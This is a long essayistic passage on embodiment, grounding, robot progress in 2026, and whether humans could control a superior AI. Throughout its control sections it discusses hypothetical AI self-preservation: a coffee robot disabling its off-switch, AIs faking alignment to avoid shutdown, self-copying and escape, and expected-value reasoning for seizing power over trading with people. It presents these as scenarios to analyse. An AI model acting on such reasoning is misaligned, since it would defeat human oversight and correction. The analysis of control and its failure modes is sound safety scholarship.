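A program that has only text faces what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese can look up any word, but finds only more Chinese words. To understand them, the learner has to connect some of the words to something other than words.

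Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that intelligence needs this connection but deny that it needs a body. They define grounding as the way symbols get consistent meanings from things outside the symbols, and embodiment as presence in physical space. They count an agent as intelligent if it has four properties, and argue that a program without a body could have each of them:

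- *Motivation* requires an agent to rank some states above others. A program that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, but it can get one from outside, for example from people's ratings of its answers. Living things have the goal of staying alive, which is difficult and never finished, but a digital goal could be just as demanding.
- *Prediction* doesn't even require grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistics alone.
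- *Understanding causes* requires an agent to act and see what changes. It can do this with files and websites as well as with physical objects.
- *Learning from experience* requires an agent to tell good results from bad ones and adjust. Programs have learned Go and chess this way without touching a board.

They then imagine a language model that runs on a server, writes its own tools and browses the internet. Someone asks it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, works out which work pays best, and does more of that. A cooperative human transfers money and gets the AI past websites that block bots, but does only what the AI instructs, so all the ideas come from the AI.

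Something like this now seems quite feasible, and it is hard to see what a body would add to the agent's business sense. But the general argument depends on the list of four properties. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions, and someone who thinks that intelligence includes judgement in Cantwell Smith's sense will want to add a fifth property.

They also concede that physical intuition may well require a body, but say that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. The concession matters more for full superiority, which also covers physical tasks such as carrying a full tray across a crowded room. An AI without a body could be far more intelligent than people by this definition of intelligence and still do worse at such a task, so it would not be fully superior. Even the agent in the thought experiment has its human helper do manual work.

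All general intelligences so far have been human, so the claim that *intelligence* needs a body rests on what Bakshi (2026) calls a sample of one. *What General Intelligence Requires* lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, including grounding. It admits a constraint only if any general intelligence would need it, not if humans merely happen to satisfy it. Without this rule, any trait all humans share, such as having a liver, could count as a requirement. Bakshi is not optimistic about AI and argues that no single advance, including ever larger models, will satisfy all the constraints. But the human case shows only that a body is one way to get grounding, not that it is the only way.

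### What robots can do in late 2026

Full superiority depends partly on how well AI can use hands. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this type. The company tested it on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot, Apollo 2, moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the line needed them. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long they took or how fast the line was running.

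Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models, which were not designed for robots, controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

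The table combines results from this test with figures for Gemini Robotics 2.5, three of which come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report.

| Task | AI and robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting car parts | Gemini Robotics 2.5, real humanoid | 96% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | Gemini Robotics 2.5, real robot | 93% (earlier model: 0%) |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5, real robot | 75% (earlier model: 29%) |
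| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5, real robot | 52% (earlier model: 0%) |
| Playing a melody on a toy piano | GPT-6.2 Astra, simulated humanoid | 10 of 10 |
| Adding a number on an abacus | GPT-6.2 Astra, simulated humanoid | 10 of 10 |
| Fitting a part onto a cart | GPT-6.2 Astra, simulated humanoid | 10 of 10 |
| Putting a dish into a dishwasher rack | All models, simulated humanoid | 5 of 90 |
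| Putting laundry into a washing machine | All models, simulated humanoid | None |

These robots are well short of human performance at housework, and a factory may need them to get more than 96% of brackets right. If each bracket has a 4% chance of going wrong, all 20 brackets in a container will be right only 44% of the time.

The failures seem to depend on the task and on how the model is connected to the robot, rather than on the model never having had a childhood. The models did well when the robot had to press keys or slide beads, and badly when it had to handle plates and cloth. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to control the robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained to move the robot.

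The gap is also closing quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot software, tracks five sets of test tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, and then to 43% in the next three months. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. But general-purpose language models now hold the first two places in the company's index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. This challenges the tradition that began with Dreyfus, because models that learned largely without a body were the best at controlling one. Ma and Narayanan's concession to that tradition, that AI would probably become intelligent *first* in a body, now looks too generous.

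### Predictions that failed

Critics of disembodied AI have often set its limits too low. In 1965, Dreyfus wrote scornfully about the chess programs of the day, and two years later he lost to one called Mac Hack. He maintained that he had only described existing programs and had not predicted that they would never play well.

In their first edition, Landgrebe and Smith called it "impossible to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. This prediction about appropriate responses was wrong. By 2025, as Ma and Narayanan report, language models had passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The second edition, published that year, still has a chapter on why machines will not master human language. Its defenders can say that passing for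 human is not the same as mastery. Fjelland, for example, expects chatbots always to remain unreliable, because a computer that is not in the world cannot tell reality from appearance.

The designer of a set of challenges for humanoid robots made a similar mistake about touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had expected some of the tasks, such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter, to require a sense of force. Within months, robots that relied on vision alone did them after training on many demonstrations by human operators.

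Forecasts about robots have more often been too optimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected decades of them. In 1983, a Wall Street analyst put the real market for personal robots ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020. Sceptics have mostly been wrong in overestimating how much language and reasoning depend on a body, while optimists have mostly been wrong about housework. If people continue to outperform AI at something for some time, it is more likely to be handling laundry than conversation.

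## Whether the things AI lacks give humans control over it

If AI always lacked something human, such as a will of its own, feelings or a mortal body, people would keep an advantage over it. But that advantage would give them control only if it helped them direct the AI or stop it. For example, being able to read is an advantage people have over tigers, but it doesn't help them stop a tiger from attacking.

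### Machines that want nothing

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our evolutionary past, when clever primates gained status and had more offspring. But intelligence by itself doesn't create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI never went through. The drive to dominate also varies among intelligent animals. Male Asian elephants often fight for dominance, while the females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy.

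On a stricter version of the argument, AI has no goals of its own. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, unlike an organism's basic goal of staying alive, which nobody gave it. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) adds that a chatbot's unpredictability is no sign of independence, because developers deliberately built randomness into it.

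But a goal can cause trouble wherever it came from. The usual reply to LeCun and Zador is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some means, such as resources and continued operation, are useful for most goals. Russell made this argument to them in an online exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagines a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the human has a 1% chance of stopping the robot, leaving the button alone is worth 0.99 points on average and pressing it is worth 1, so the robot will press it even though it has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

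The same reasoning applies when nobody knows what the AI's goal is. Suppose the AI is equally likely to prefer any of four possible outcomes. If switching it off leads to one of them and leaving it on keeps the other three possible, it does better by staying on in three cases out of four. With 100 outcomes, it does better in 99 cases out of 100. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this precise using an agent with randomly generated goals. He finds some truth in the claim that such an agent would tend to seek power, but thinks the claim may not predict much. Each option often opens some possibilities and closes others, and nobody can say which gives the agent more power without knowing what it wants. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, presumably because that power would make almost every outcome possible.

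But people don't choose an AI's goals at random, and LeCun relies on this in his answers to Russell. He says the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also thinks nobody competent would build a superintelligent machine without safeguards in its objective, or without a way to add more later. He compares Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and asks, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

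The point about delivered coffee holds only for tasks that end. Managing a company's supply chain, an example in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), does not end, and neither does much of the other work companies want from AI. Safeguards help. If the robot loses 10 points for pressing the button, it will leave the button alone. But it might instead lock the kitchen door, which also keeps the human away from the switch and carries no penalty unless the designers thought to add one. Another participant in the exchange, Richard Mallah, objected that there are too many such caveats to write them all into the objective.

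LeCun mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks when this turned out badly. Russell took the same case as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. The case supports both points, since Facebook made the mistake but could still change the system to correct it. LeCun expects such corrections to be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. His case for control then depends on people being able to rewrite an AI's goals even if it has a reason to stop them, rather than on AI having no will. Whether people would be able to do this is the central question in the debate about control.

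### How much power an AI would seek

Instrumental convergence has its own critics. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own power.

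None of these claims implies the next. More money would help Thorstad, a philosopher, achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Arguments for catastrophe depend on the last claim, and he finds no good argument for it. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would not take over the world to get it. To take over, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering humanity, or care so much about another goal that the goal outweighed the harm.

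Thorstad is right that the claims are separate, but his evidence that AI will have scruples is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, what it would do as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that it understood the problem, but a model gives up nothing by refusing in a conversation.

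The weaker claims also matter for control, because an AI that sometimes avoids being switched off is not fully controllable, even if it has no plan to disempower humanity. The danger depends on how far the AI would go, and Thorstad's argument is somewhat reassuring about that. People may disagree partly because they need different amounts of reassurance. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting an AI's values right, but that Russell would not, given what is at stake.

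Like any other tool, an AI with no desires of its own could still be used by someone with great ambitions. Bengio pointed out that this danger does not require superintelligence.

### Who ought to lead

Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, accepts that AI may become conscious and surpass people at almost everything. But he thinks it will never have a central nervous system, because one can only be grown, not manufactured or simulated. In his view, people know that murder is wrong because they have felt pain, fear and loss. Only a being with such feelings can fully understand the consequences of its actions and so develop lasting ethics. An AI might imitate empathy perfectly, as some psychopaths do, and abandon it as soon as it calculated that something else was better. Stewart concludes that humans should remain the leaders of society and of the universe.

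A nervous system is not enough for good leadership, since psychopaths have one too. It is also unclear why an AI would need to have suffered to treat suffering as a strong reason to act. But even if Stewart is right about both feelings and ethics, his argument about who ought to rule doesn't settle who will, just as a court's eviction order doesn't by itself remove the tenant.

Stewart's own paper describes how people might fail to do this. He thinks an AI might take "active and desperate measures" to prevent its deactivation, and that no safeguard can guarantee that an AI able to rewrite itself will stay ethical. For example, an AI with firm instructions never to become psychopathic might copy itself without its ethical constraints to study the result, and the copy might escape. On his account, lacking a nervous system makes AI less fit to rule and more dangerous, but it doesn't make AI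 weaker.

The argument could still affect control by changing people's choices. Stewart worries that people will hand over power willingly, because it may seem selfish to hold back a superior intelligence. If he persuaded enough of them that superior ability gives AI no right to lead, they might keep making decisions they would otherwise have delegated. This would work only while they could still refuse.

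### A body that people could hurt

If an AI had a human-like body and life, people could do to it what they do to each other. This gives the requirement thesis a second route, which doesn't treat obedience as a skill:

1. A fully superior AI would need a human-like body and life.
2. People can hurt, confine and threaten anything that has such a body and life.
3. People can control whatever they can hurt, confine and threaten.
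4. People could therefore control any fully superior AI.

Step 1 depends on the strongest claims that philosophers make about bodies, and these are doubtful. Step 3 is false as it stands. Every dictator has a body, and a single guard could kill most of them, but millions of people have failed to control their dictators. Being able to destroy something is also different from being able to direct it. LeCun told Russell that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. But a virus cannot make that person do anything useful.

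Threats can direct someone only if the expected penalty is greater than what they would gain by disobeying. If an AI would gain 10 from breaking a rule and lose 100 if caught, people would have to catch it more than 10% of the time. An AI that was better than people at hiding its actions might keep the chance of being caught below that. Humans have always been vulnerable to each other, and laws still don't stop all crime, so threats could not make AI fully controllable either.

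Deterrence conflicts with the hope that AI will have no will of its own. A machine that wants nothing has nothing to lose, so nobody can threaten it. To make AI deterrable, engineers would have to give it something to care about, which would also give it a reason to resist. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes the likely result. An AI at the mercy of whoever controls it has an incentive to pretend to be aligned, and perhaps to act before people can shut it down or modify it.

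### Dennett on robots and contracts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that people could punish an AI. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) recalls asking students at Tufts University to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He thought the difficulty was that robots, like Superman, are "too invulnerable to be able to make a credible promise", not that they would fail to understand the clauses. No penalty for breaking a promise would matter to them. Prison would barely inconvenience an AI unless its designers had given it a wanderlust it could not switch off, and dismantling it would not kill it if someone kept the software.

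He asks what would happen to human morality if people could make backups of themselves. Someone could dive off a high bridge on Saturday without a bungee cord and be restored on Sunday from Friday night's copy. They would lose only a day of memories, so death would be much less of a threat. An AI that backed itself up every hour would never lose more than an hour of memories.

This is a problem for step 2 whenever the AI's mind is software, even if it has a humanoid body. *Consciousness Not Needed* (Conscious Entities, 2019), a blog post on Dennett's views, contrasts such minds with human minds, which exist only once. It mentions building in "some pain function" as a possible exception, but an AI that could modify itself might remove the pain. A defender of the second route could insist that a fully superior AI must be impossible to copy, as people are, but it is hard to see what this would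 make the AI better at.

Dennett's conclusion is too strong in one respect. Backups protect an AI's existence but not everything it might care about, so people could still penalise it if they controlled something it wanted. The paperclip maximiser in Häggström's example gave in to a threat against paperclips. An AI that had to finish a job by Friday would fail if people locked it up until Monday. People could also penalise an AI by deleting its backups, if they knew where all of them were.

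Humans might be unable to hold a superintelligence to a deal. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, considers a deal in which people let an AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the universe's resources. It recommends against the deal, partly because people would have no way to punish the AI afterwards.

Dennett would avoid the problem by building tools instead of agents and licensing the people who operate them, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators. Revoking a licence penalizes the operator, who cannot undo the loss by restoring a backup as an AI could.

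### Bodies as limits

A body might also make an AI easier to control by limiting what it can do, whether or not it can suffer. The forum post *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI* suggests that bodies could be a safety feature because they limit experience to what the senses can take in from one place. They also delay action, because muscles have to contract and objects have inertia. The post warns of an "Efficiency Paradox": developers want AI that needs less hardware and power, but this could remove the physical limits that keep an AI local and comprehensible.

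The warning seems right about copying. A model that needs a large data centre is easier to find and shut down than one that runs on millions of phones. But the post's argument for bodies is weaker. A robot's body doesn't confine an AI that runs elsewhere, and one AI could control thousands of robots at once. People could also add the delay without a body, for example by making an AI wait a day before each payment.

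In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao sees almost no special danger in AI without a body. He accepts ordinary fears, such as drones that kill or programs that misdiagnose X-rays, but thinks talk of superintelligence makes no sense unless there is, in Nagel's phrase, something it is like to be the AI. He argues that people take words such as "intelligence" and "intention" from their own experience and extend them to machines by extrapolating some measurable skill, such as how many moves ahead a program can look. Rao jokes that by this measure a printed bus timetable thinks 1,000 moves ahead.

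Rao thinks there is more likely to be something it is like to be an AI if the AI has a location in the world and a material body it cares about. GPT-3, the language model he discusses, had neither. It learned from the internet, which he calls a junk heap of text and images rather than a world. He allows that an AI with a body and well-structured experience might one day pose a distinctive danger, but he considers this about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

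The timetable example is a good objection to measuring intelligence by one number. But a planning program, unlike a timetable, can find another route when a road closes, whether or not the program is conscious. Russell's coffee robot doesn't need to be conscious either, since it presses the button as a result of arithmetic.

In a comment posted on his behalf under the essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked what Rao thinks would happen if researchers did train capable AI in robot bodies. Byrnes rejects three answers Rao might give. The first is that nobody will ever do this, to which Byrnes replies that "never" is a very long time. The second is that such an AI would not want to crush humanity, but Byrnes says nobody has solved alignment. The third is that it would be unable to, but Byrnes says people will eventually be able to run something like the mind of the mathematician John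 von Neumann 100 times faster, in as many copies as they like. This is a strong objection, especially now that companies are putting AI into humanoid robots. If Rao is right that AI needs a body to be dangerous in a new way, then giving it one is a reason for more caution.

### What AI needs from people

In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts that AI may one day surpass people at cognitive tasks. But AI would start without workers, factories or raw materials, and he thinks people could remain safe by keeping firm control of the physical world. His argument doesn't rely on any claim about minds.

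Lee compares a superintelligence to the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. Szilard could not build one alone. The project took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of people, and President Truman decided how to use the bombs. An AI with an idea for a weapon would need similar help. If it killed everyone with a virus instead, nobody would be left to repair the power lines and servers that keep it running.

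Needing people is not the same as being under their control. Humans depend on bees to pollinate many crops and could not easily replace them, but bees have no say over what humans do, because they can't go on strike. Dependence gives people control over an AI only under three conditions:

- The AI needs something that people provide.
- It cannot replace that thing, or do without it, before people act.
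- People can jointly withhold it, and can bear the cost of doing so.

*Electricity* comes closest to meeting all three. Every AI needs it, none can yet build and run its own power stations without people, and cutting it off works at once. But it is hard for countries to act jointly. Suppose copies of an AI run in 20 countries, and each country has an independent 95% chance of shutting down its data centres when asked. The chance that all 20 would do so is only 36%. A shutdown could also become too harmful if hospitals and water supplies came to depend on the same AI.

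People would also need to operate the grid without the AI. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 200,000 people in Ukraine, and workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. Lee recommends keeping such systems off the internet, under the control of people on site. This would be sensible even if no AI ever rebelled, since criminals and hostile governments also attack these systems.

*Repair work* is also essential, but withholding it takes longer to have an effect. If 2% of an AI's servers broke down each month and nobody repaired them, 78% would still work after a year, and about half after almost three years. Other equipment, such as cooling, might fail sooner, but the AI could have a long time to find other repairers, possibly robots. Lee thought it would take a few decades for robots to do a large share of physical work, but given their recent progress it could be sooner.

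People could try to preserve this dependence. One reader of Understanding AI proposed banning robots with human dexterity, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another preferred to allow repair robots but require an operator on site. The first reader replied that the rule must be enforceable worldwide, because breaking it would be profitable. The reader added that inspectors can detect dexterous hands more easily than a hidden internet connection. The ban would be very expensive, as its proposer admitted, and it would protect people only if they also refused to do the repairs when they needed to stop the AI.

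Another reader pointed out that an AI could also earn money in remote jobs and use it to hire workers in cities it could never visit. Those workers might not know that their employer was an AI, in which case they couldn't refuse to work for it on those grounds. Human staff in Amazon warehouses already pack whatever items a computer assigns them.

Lee's reply relies on *legal authority*. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers that wants to build an army of killer robots. Almost everywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. The argument is persuasive about secret armies, but less so about an AI whose activities look like ordinary business. Such an AI could use a human director to get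 its permits, and a single lenient country might be enough. Governments can jointly withhold legal authority, but an AI needs it only while they can enforce their laws against it.

*Lived experience* gives people the least control, even if AI can never have it, because most work doesn't require it. An AI may need people's judgement if its goal is to please them, but it could meet that goal by making them think they are pleased. People also couldn't all agree to withhold their experience, because they have already written so much of it down.

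## Controlling AI that is superior in many respects but not all

People can use AI themselves, decide how much power to give it, and often check work that they could not have done. These advantages are more useful for controlling AI than having lived a human life, which helps little. If they last, people could control an AI that is ahead of them in most respects. This argument depends more on how people build and use AI than on permanent limits to what AI can do.

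### Skill without aims

In his blog post *It's not Intelligence* (Conscious Entities, 2016), Peter Hankins objects that people who expect AI to overtake humans treat intelligence as a single quality. He separates it into three: *computation*, which is moving numbers around according to rules; *inventiveness*, which is whatever allows people to keep designing better machines; and *agency*, which is having desires, plans and intentions. He thinks AI cannot overtake people in agency, because something either is an agent or is not.

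A machine can be fast and original without having its own aims, and vice versa. If machines without aims can supply the speed and the ideas, people can use them too, and rebellious AIs would have "no natural advantage over any of us". Hankins saw few signs of originality in AI in 2016. The mathematical results of 2026 have changed that, but they fit his main point because the people who asked for the proofs now have them.

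Suppose an AI with its own aims looks for flaws in a bank's software. The bank can run an equally good tool on the same software and repair what it finds, which helps but doesn't make the bank safe. If there are 100 flaws and each side independently finds 90% of them, the bank misses ten and the AI finds about nine of those, when it may need only one. So even when equal tools remove the AI's advantage in skill, it can still have the advantage that attackers often have over defenders.

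Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that humans will have AI tools by the time there are AI agents, which pursue goals by themselves, so the usual comparison with unaided humans overstates the agents' advantage. An agent that made art would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. Grace concludes that tools would narrow the gap between humans and agents, which would make any loss of control slower and easier to prevent. She does not conclude that humans with tools would be better than agents.

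*Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer Eric Drexler (2019), describes what a world of such tools would look like. AI research consists of separate tasks, such as developing training algorithms, designing chips and writing tests, and developers can automate each one without building a single system that is good at everything. AI could therefore improve very quickly, even to a superhuman level, without any single AI rewriting itself. The result would be a range of AI services, including one that develops new services when people ask for them.

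Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A superhuman translator would need to know a great deal about the world, but its task would still end once it had translated the last sentence. Trying to gain money or avoid being switched off would make it worse at translating. Drexler bases this argument on the orthogonality thesis, which people usually cite to argue that AI is dangerous. The thesis implies that even a very intelligent system can have a limited goal, such as translating a page by noon.

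Drexler expects people to build some agents too, but thinks they would arrive in a world that already had superhuman services, including ones for security. He admits that such services could also strengthen criminals and help people build dangerous agents. The organisations that use these services might also pursue money and influence without limit, even if none of their AI did.

### Why companies build agents anyway

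The usual reply is that people will not be satisfied with tools. Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people want the money from buying a stock for a few microseconds, not excellent advice about which stock to buy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more like agents because users want this and it makes business sense. A commenter on Hankins's post pointed out that a company could refuse to use unpredictable AI, but would then lose business to companies that took the risk.

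Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, argues that agents would win partly because there is an incentive to remove slow human approvals, the same incentive the slow executive's shareholders had. If human review takes up half the time a trading program needs to make a decision, making the program itself infinitely fast would only double the overall speed.

The other reason is that agents learn better. An AI that can act can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question. An agent can also do everything a tool can, by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may well recommend that its owner use it as an agent, because it is one of the owner's most effective resources.

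Gwern was right about demand, since companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. But the argument that agents can do everything that tools do does not show how much better agents are. This matters because people might accept slightly worse performance in return for control.

How much a human decision slows a task also depends on how long the rest of the task takes. If a person needs an hour to approve something that takes an AI one minute, the task takes 61 times as long. An hour spent approving a three-month project adds only about 0.05%. For this reason, Grace expects agents to have their clearest advantage in brief, fast tasks. Drexler likewise accepts that armies and traders may have to leave tactical decisions to AI, but sees much less pressure to hand over strategic ones, where speed matters less, the stakes are higher and people can evaluate advice before acting.

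Chess gives some reason to doubt that humans can stay involved without reducing performance much. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. As Gwern recounts, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly chose between moves that programs suggested, which still helped them win. From around 2007, however, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare the openings.

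Unlike a strategic decision, chess has a definition of winning that everyone already agrees on. A government that asks an AI for an energy plan has to decide how much it cares about cost, pollution and dependence on foreign suppliers. People could keep setting these priorities even if all their suggestions for carrying out the plan made it worse. But they would need to understand the options well enough to choose between them.

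### Capability and power

Even an agent that is much more capable than people may have little power over them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies can transform society, but it takes decades for people to find uses for them and for organisations to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They predict that controlling AI will be a growing part of people's jobs.

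*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, describes a diagram that compares two views of how greater capability might lead to loss of control. On the superintelligence view, capability brings power almost automatically, so safety depends on what a powerful AI would do. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, people can intervene earlier by limiting how much power a capable AI gets. They favour familiar engineering methods, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. An AI that schedules deliveries, for example, would have no access to the company's bank account. Even if it were brilliant at finance, it could not move money unless it broke in or persuaded someone to help.

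Grace argues that intelligence alone brings little power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge, equipment and institutions that other people built over many generations. Even within one society, the cleverest people do not rule the rest. By the estimates Grace cites, Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

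An AI could use much of what Bob uses, and Grace suspects that AI will be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. But Bob also has legal rights, wages and property. If an AI has none of these, the profits from its work go to its owners. Grace also separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that whoever has more power will tend to gain still more, which would help people, since they start with nearly all the power. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will eventually gain more power, even from a much weaker starting position, and she knows of no good reason to believe this.

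Grace's examples support this only for modest differences in intelligence. Human geniuses differ far less from average people than people do from chimpanzees, and being there first did not let chimpanzees keep control of their surroundings. Grace replies that the range of human ability is often wide, as it is in chess. This is true of single skills, but it doesn't show what would happen if one side were ahead in science, planning and persuasion together.

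Grace also compares AI with companies. Companies pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power, and do things far beyond the ability of any individual, but they have not taken over the world. Anyone who argues that AI will do so has to explain what makes AI different. One possible difference is that companies are made of people, who can refuse to take part in a plan or tell the police about it. This check would be much weaker in a company staffed by AI.

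In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the possibility of rapid change more seriously. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect its effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Such delays give people time to respond, like the growing season that the slow executive's company has to wait for.

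People have strong reasons to remove such bottlenecks, though. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to know how to make drug testing faster. Dkalish expects the profit motive and competition between the United States and China to speed up adoption. And a delay gives people control only if they use the time to find problems and act on them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want a broad set of defences, of which aligning AI is only one. They think the most neglected is society's *resilience*, its ability to withstand and recover from harm.

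### When more power for AI means less for people

People do not necessarily lose power when AI gains it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from *power-over*, the ability to make others do what they would not otherwise do. Only power-over requires someone to be subject to it. When a researcher cures cancer, both the researcher and the patients who recover gain power-to.

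Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect AI to seek power-to, the ability to bring about outcomes, but this does not imply that people would become less powerful. The philosopher Bales describes two ways they still could. An AI might seek power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Even an AI that is indifferent to people might take resources they need or change the world in ways that make it harder for them to live well.

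Both dangers depend on the scope of the AI's goals. A trading system whose goal is to advise on one trade within the next minute has no use for a country's entire electricity supply. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, by any means and with no end date, can always use more electricity. It also has a reason to prevent even minor human interference, which might slightly reduce its profits. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI will have goals of this kind.

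Bales describes a case in which people keep a good deal of power but lose control of AI. Humans govern the Earth and live well, while AI systems run a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People can still make choices about their own lives, but have no say over most of what happens. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, but it is at least a loss of control over AI, because people could not correct or stop what those systems were doing.

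An AI that wanted power over people would also need abilities within a certain range, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weaker AI could not overpower people, while one far enough ahead would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from their resistance. Partial superiority could be the most dangerous condition in this respect, because an AI might be strong enough to seize power but still need people for some kinds of work. An AI far beyond the zone could still harm people by taking resources they need.

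Even an AI within the zone might prefer trade to force, as countries often do. Suppose that, to an AI, trading with people is worth 60, successfully taking control is worth 100, and a failed attempt is worth −100 because people shut it down. Force is the better choice only if it has more than an 80% chance of success. But if robots have replaced most human labour and trade is worth only 10, the threshold falls to 55%. As an AI became more capable, it would probably have a better chance of success and less to gain from trade, so a stable arrangement could become unstable even if the AI's goals didn't change.

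Bales mentions that people could make force less worthwhile by using other AI systems, or by allying with some AIs against others. Hankins makes the same point about tools. This works only if those systems are good enough and take people's side. Bales considers the arguments for the most extreme kinds of disempowerment speculative, and the question unsettled.

### Checking a proof that nobody could read

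People may also be able to control what they accept from an AI by checking its work. This is useful if checking the work is much easier than doing it, and mathematics is the clearest example.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a minute for eight hours a day would take 97 years. But Alpöge and Claude had written it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that they certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later used his own computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version, which a person could read in about five months at the same speed.

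A proof checker only has to establish that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results according to fixed rules. It does not have to understand why anyone would take that step. The core of Lean that does this is a fairly small program. It is far less intelligent than the AI that found the proof, but that doesn't make it any more likely to accept a false step. It also can't be persuaded to accept one, whereas Yudkowsky's human gatekeepers could be persuaded to change their minds.

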